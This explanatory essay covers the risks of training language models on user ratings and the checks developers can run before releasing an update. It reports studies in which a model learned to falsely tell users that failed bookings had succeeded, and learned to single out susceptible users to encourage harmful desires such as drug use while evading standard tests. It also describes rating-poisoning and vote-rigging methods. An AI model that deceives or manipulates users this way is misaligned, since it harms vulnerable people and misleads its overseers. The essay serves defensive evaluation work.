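Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on user ratings could lead to. The researchers started with Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters and ordinary safety training. It talked with simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and politics. Another language model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama 3 on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

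When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. The booking assistant, for example, learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they gave a thumbs up when the model encouraged a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful desires, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A model that encouraged everyone would have lost approval from nearly all its users, so telling the two groups apart earned the most reward.

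A release test could easily miss this. Among 1,000 random conversations, about 20 would involve susceptible users, and those users would be pleased. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

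An obvious weakness of this experiment is that the users weren't real. Williams and colleagues admit that their setup for advice on risky choices was unrealistic, and they argue only that a small minority of real users might behave like the susceptible ones. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. In its accounts of GPT-4o, OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled anyone out, but it does say that memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Memory would also give a model the cues it needs to tell users apart.

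A developer could test an update with real people before release, using experiments like those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Those experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. The developer would have to recruit susceptible people deliberately, because an average over all participants would hide effects on a 2% minority.

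### How a few raters can bias a model

A single user can have a large effect on a rare topic. Sixty comparisons would make no visible difference to work emails, but the email company receives only about 60 a year on letters of condolence. Suppose 42 of those favour plain letters, which makes the reward for plain letters 0.85 higher than for ornate ones. A funeral director then adds 60 comparisons, all favouring ornate letters. Plain letters now have 42 wins out of 120, and the difference becomes −0.62. With β = 0.1, the assistant switches from favouring plain letters by about 4,800 to one to favouring ornate ones by about 490 to one. The funeral director is sincere, but someone trying to distort the model could have the same effect.

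A large dataset doesn't necessarily dilute a persistent user's ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested how far one ordinary user's ratings could shift a model with 7 billion parameters. With 200 misleading ratings among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. In a test with false financial news, the number of misleading ratings mattered more than their share. Adding 100 of them to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. This is probably because the misleading ratings all shift the model in the same direction, and the ordinary ratings are mostly about other things, so they don't counteract the shift.

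The effect was usually much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. In most runs it reverted to what it had learned before, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were misleading, only 16% of its answers repeated the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of its solutions. With direct preference optimisation, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of written ones. Hillel and colleagues call these rates comparable to their main results, but they look much lower. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these effects.

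People can also exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, one rater can make the policy trained on the group's feedback almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating how much she cares about something that doesn't matter to anyone else.

Careless answers cause problems even when nobody is answering strategically. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove the remaining raters were right, but it shows how much can depend on which raters a developer keeps.

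Even truthful, careful ratings can mislead if somebody chooses who rates what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (*Feedback Gerrymandering*, 2026) used past answers to predict which people would judge which chatbot responses unsafe, then assigned raters accordingly. Everyone did the same amount of work, every response had the same number of raters, and the balance of men and women stayed the same. In one design, the share of new responses that the trained model classified as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points. In three others, it rose by 5 to 9 points, and one of those results could have been chance. A developer who reports only how many people took part hasn't ruled out this effect.

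### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from each account count towards training. If the email company used at most five condolence comparisons per account each year, plain letters would still have a clear lead, with 42 wins out of 65, after counting the funeral director's choices. The limit has to apply to each topic separately, because 60 comparisons from one account in a year wouldn't look excessive as a total. It doesn't stop someone with many accounts.

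Looking for repeated patterns helps against crude manipulation. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested defences for a website where people vote on AI models. Detecting duplicate votes removed 80% of the gain from one form of rigging. Filtering unusual votes worked less well against subtler forms, which still raised a model by more than six places in the ranking.

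#### Robust averaging

Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. Suppose five people rate the importance of warmth at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.4 and the median is 2. If the last person claims 50 instead of 4, the average rises to 11.6 but the median stays at 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a reward function for each person and taking the median of each weight, allowing for uncertainty. Under their assumptions, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks as each person supplies more data. One assumption is that the system can adjust every feature of its answers independently, which is hard to do with warmth and brevity in an email.

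The median also gives no extra weight to strong feelings, even when people have good reason for them. If three people mildly enjoy a joke (+1 each) and it deeply hurts two others (−10 each), the average is −3.4 but the median is +1. This seems an acceptable risk for the tone of emails, but not for decisions that could seriously harm a minority.

No method avoids the trade-off completely. The same paper proves that a method that never gives any of k raters a reason to lie can produce a policy as little as 1/k as good for the group as the best one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using voting rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, such as those that always choose the option that beats every other head to head, if there is one. Ranked Pairs, which also handled the updated panel well, is one of these rules.

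#### Removing suspicious data

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had reversed them, without trying to work out which ones are false. They tested this with 30% of 160,000 comparisons reversed, which they describe as a severe test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data. When the reversals were concentrated in the most influential comparisons, removing those comparisons cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, removal reduced the distance by only 9% more than a simple penalty on changes did. When few comparisons were false, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit.

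This defence has another drawback for a developer tracking value change. The most influential comparisons are between very different answers, such as a brisk draft and a chatty one, and these are also the most likely to show that people's tastes have reversed.

Identifying manipulated comparisons individually can work very badly. In tests on image generators, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) found that statistical detectors caught at most 8.6% of manipulated comparisons while flagging 5% of honest ones. At these rates, if the email company had 100 manipulated comparisons among 20,000, it would catch at most about nine and flag 995 honest ones.

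Reviewing accounts may be more productive. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) first look for products whose overall ratings have an unusual pattern, then check which accounts keep appearing among those products' raters. They added simulated manipulators to real Amazon reviews and measured how often a manipulator's account ranked as more suspicious than an ordinary one. The method did no better than chance when manipulators used each account only once, but as reuse increased, it ranked them correctly up to 80% of the time. Nobody has shown that it works on feedback for AI systems.

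A real change in values also produces unusual totals. The first people to change look like persistent dissenters, and a developer who removes them will delay the update until the change is widespread. Some methods even reverse the answers of raters who usually disagree with the others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes such a method but warns that it is appropriate only when all raters share the same goal, because otherwise it could override a legitimate minority. A person should therefore review unusual clusters. The developer can also ask newly recruited people the same questions, and their answers will confirm a real change but not a campaign by a few accounts.

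### Six checks

No single test would have caught every problem described so far. A developer needs several that fail in different ways:

| Check | Failure it finds | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recent judgements kept out of training | A model that is still out of date | Bad answers that people like |
| Fixed set of behaviours | Loss of known safeguards | Problems nobody thought to list |
| Results by group | Harm that the average hides | Harm to very small or unrecorded groups |
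| Comparison with the previous model | Changes in tone or quality that no score measures | Slow decline over many versions |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only in real use | Harm that takes months, or that users enjoy |
| Rollback rule | Delay once a problem is visible | Harm already done |

To test the updated reward model against recent judgements, the developer should recruit new people and assign questions to them at random. Product ratings are unsuitable because the accounts that distorted the training data could distort the test too. The developer then counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that a person chose. The model can't match every choice because people are inconsistent. If someone picks the chattier of two drafts 73% of the time, a model that always scores that draft higher will match only 73% of their choices. Another limitation is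 that the model will do well with people whose tastes the AI has already influenced.

**Fixed behaviours.** The email company's list might include refusing to write threats, admitting when something has failed, and criticising a bad plan that the user is proud of. A named person has to explicitly approve any change to these behaviours. This check catches forgetting and some manipulation of ratings. Each test should vary what the model knows about the user, because the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues misbehaved only with certain people. The number of trials also matters, because a model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

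When the developer breaks down an update's results by group, small groups need extra judgements, or their results will be too uncertain to use. The developer should choose the groups beforehand, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find one that seems worse off.

Developers should compare an updated model with the previous one by showing people answers from both without revealing which is which. With only two options and a majority vote, nobody gains by voting against their real preference. But a few votes can decide a close result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, could change which model came first. Their check takes minutes on a laptop and identifies the votes responsible, so a developer can run it before relying on a narrow win. Developers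 should also compare each new version with one from a year or two ago, because a model could become slightly more flattering with every update and never look much different from its predecessor.

**Staged release.** The company could give the update to 1% of users for a week, then to 10%, and then to everyone. If it has 200,000 users, the first stage would reach 2,000, including about 40 susceptible users if 2% are susceptible. OpenAI's small A/B test was a stage like this, and it failed because the company was watching whether users were happy. At each stage, people other than the users should read a sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this, including some who seem unusually dependent on the assistant.

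**Rollback.** The company should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the previous model, who can order it and how quickly it must happen. For instance, the company could roll back if users rewrite more than 58 of 400 drafts, the alarm level described earlier. One worrying report from a tester should be enough to pause the next stage. After a rollback, the company has to keep the withdrawn model's ratings out of training, because the thumbs-ups people gave to flattery would help make the next model flattering too.

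### When most people gain and one group loses

Suppose the email company tests an update on 1,000 recent judgements, each from a different person. Agreement rises from 70% to 74% overall, but falls from 68% to 60% among the 100 people who write in their second language.

If the company had tested each model on a separate sample of this size, the standard error of the overall change would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) = 2.0 percentage points

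That gives a margin of error of 3.9 points, so the 4-point gain would barely exceed it. For the group of 100, the margin would be 13.3 points, so an 8-point fall could easily be due to chance.

But the company tested both models on the same judgements, so only those where one model was right and the other wrong tell it anything about the change. If the new model alone was right on b of n judgements and the old model alone on c, then

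standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the models differ in this way on 160 judgements:

| People | Judgements | Only new model right | Only old model right | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | +4.0 ± 2.5 points |
| Second-language writers | 100 | 4 | 12 | −8.0 ± 7.7 points |
| Everyone else | 900 | 96 | 48 | +5.3 ± 2.6 points |

The overall gain is now clear. The group's loss is less certain than its margin suggests, because the formula is only approximate with so few informative judgements. If the models were equally good for this group, an exact calculation gives about an 8% chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction. If the company checked ten groups of this size, the chance of at least one showing such a fall by luck would be roughly one in three.

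The comparison with everyone else is stronger evidence. The change for second-language writers is 13.3 points worse than for everyone else, with a margin of 8.1, which would be surprising even after checking ten groups. So second-language writers almost certainly didn't share in the improvement, and they are probably worse off.

The company should not release the update to everyone yet. If it released an update every quarter whenever the total number of correct predictions rose, predictions for the same tenth of its users could get worse each time while the average kept rising. This update would pass that test, since the other 900 people gained 48 correct predictions and the group lost only eight.

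The company should first collect 1,000 new judgements from second-language writers, which would cost about $180 at 18 cents each, or more if these writers are hard to recruit. That would reduce the margin of error to about 2.4 points. The company should base its decision on the new judgements alone, because the first 100 were singled out for looking bad and may exaggerate the problem. Meanwhile, it can read the 12 cases that only the old model got right. Perhaps the new model treats short, plain sentences as a sign that the writer wants a brisk reply, when such sentences are just easier to write in a second language.

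The company should also set its threshold before the results arrive. If agreement has fallen by less than 3 points, the company can begin the staged release and review second-language writers' results separately at every stage. If the fall is larger, it should repair the model before releasing it to them. Other users could have the update in the meantime, as long as second-language writers can keep the old version and the company sets a date for fixing the new one.
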